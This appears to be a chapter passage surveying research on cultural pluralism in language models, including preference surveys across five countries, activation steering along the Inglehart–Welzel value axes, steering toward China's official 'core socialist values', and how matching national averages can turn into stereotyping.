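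For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, some of which the researchers had selected to express opposite values on the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Preferences varied widely within every country. By contrast, 21 language models almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English, and covered only 41% of the participants' positions. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

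This uniformity undermines the usual way of collecting preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all four of a model's answers are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of those, and the model is never trained on what the rater wanted. The uniformity may also help explain why the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ more in style than in values.

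The researchers found a simple remedy. They asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented option rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. The result also qualifies Sahu and colleagues' argument, because the models evidently had some knowledge of traditional values but rarely used it by default. The models may still lack knowledge of less documented cultures.

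Other researchers train models to express several views in a single answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with models for particular communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to express several views by itself.

### Changing a model's activations

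Researchers can also alter a model's hidden states, or *activations*. Dang and colleagues used this method, called activation steering, to move three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They wrote scenarios with two options, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with days off that employees choose. As in Yu and colleagues' study of moral foundations, they subtracted hidden states to get a direction, here from traditional to secular values, and added it as the model answered new questions:

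new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

This assumes that a culture is a position on a map and that a model can move along one axis at a time. To test the second assumption, the researchers calculated:

entanglement = movement along the other axis ÷ movement along the intended axis

A score of 0 would mean the axes were independent. With steering alone, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.81. Adding a country profile to the prompt lowered this to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen. A developer who steers a model to give more weight to parental authority might therefore also make it less accepting of homosexuality, which belongs to the other axis.

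Dang and colleagues observe that the axes are linked in people too, with a correlation of 0.47 between countries' scores. That correlation still leaves room for many exceptions. Much of Latin America is traditional but fairly self-expressive, while several formerly communist countries are secular but not very self-expressive. These combinations are hard to reach when steering a model along one axis also moves it along the other.

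Combining steering with a country profile generally brought the models closer to survey results for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. It also reduced their accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 73% to 70% in Qwen and from 61% to as low as 53% in Gemma. The scenarios only partly matched the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers predicted their scenario choices for six of the ten values.

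### Steering toward Chinese social values

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to promote 12 values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. They took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas about them. In each dilemma, one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it, typically for personal or short-term gain. After human reviewers filtered the Chinese dilemmas, the researchers translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. This produced 86,400 instances, 14,400 in each of the six languages.

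The researchers changed only the layers where the hidden states for the two options differed most, and only when the text already seemed relevant to the value. Across four models and four languages, agreement with the value-aligned options rose by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gain was for Mistral in Chinese, from 64 to 83. Directions derived from the Chinese dilemmas also worked in the other five languages. Qwen3-8B lost less than one point on tests of general knowledge.

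Most of the models already scored close to 90 before steering. The alternative was often plain selfishness, which people in most cultures would reject, so these scores don't show that the models held distinctively Chinese values. A better test would set one respectable value against another, such as harmony in the family against a daughter's freedom. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B supported freedom less than any other value. It chose the option that upheld freedom 55% of the time, and steering made almost no difference.

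The study also assumes that the 12 values represent Chinese culture. They are the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. Many Chinese people may hold them, but the researchers did not survey the public on how they would resolve the dilemmas. A model steered this way fits an official account of Chinese values, which may differ from what most people in China believe. Because the directions transfer between languages, the same technique could also promote a government's preferred values to users abroad.

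### When a better fit becomes a stereotype

A model can match a country's average and still misrepresent nearly everyone in it. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Google's Gemma 3 rated the importance of God at about 7 out of 10 for almost every group. This is close to the American average of 6.7, but the most common American answer was 10, with a second cluster at 1, so a model that always answers 7 represents neither the devout nor the unbelieving. Training a model on each group's most common answer would also misrepresent Americans, because the model would portray them all as devout.

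Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids this problem when a model simulates a population, but it doesn't show what any one person wants. The same paper cites research by Hu and Collier in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements in most of the tasks studied. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad categories can obscure differences among people in the same category.

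Survey averages can still provide useful background. If most families in a community expect to be consulted about marriage, a model can reasonably ask the woman in India how her parents might react. The average becomes a stereotype when the model uses it to decide what she values, particularly after she has said that she doesn't want to marry the man. Researchers could test for this by changing only the nationality in her message. The advice might reasonably change on things like the law or where to find help, but the model should give her refusal the same weight.
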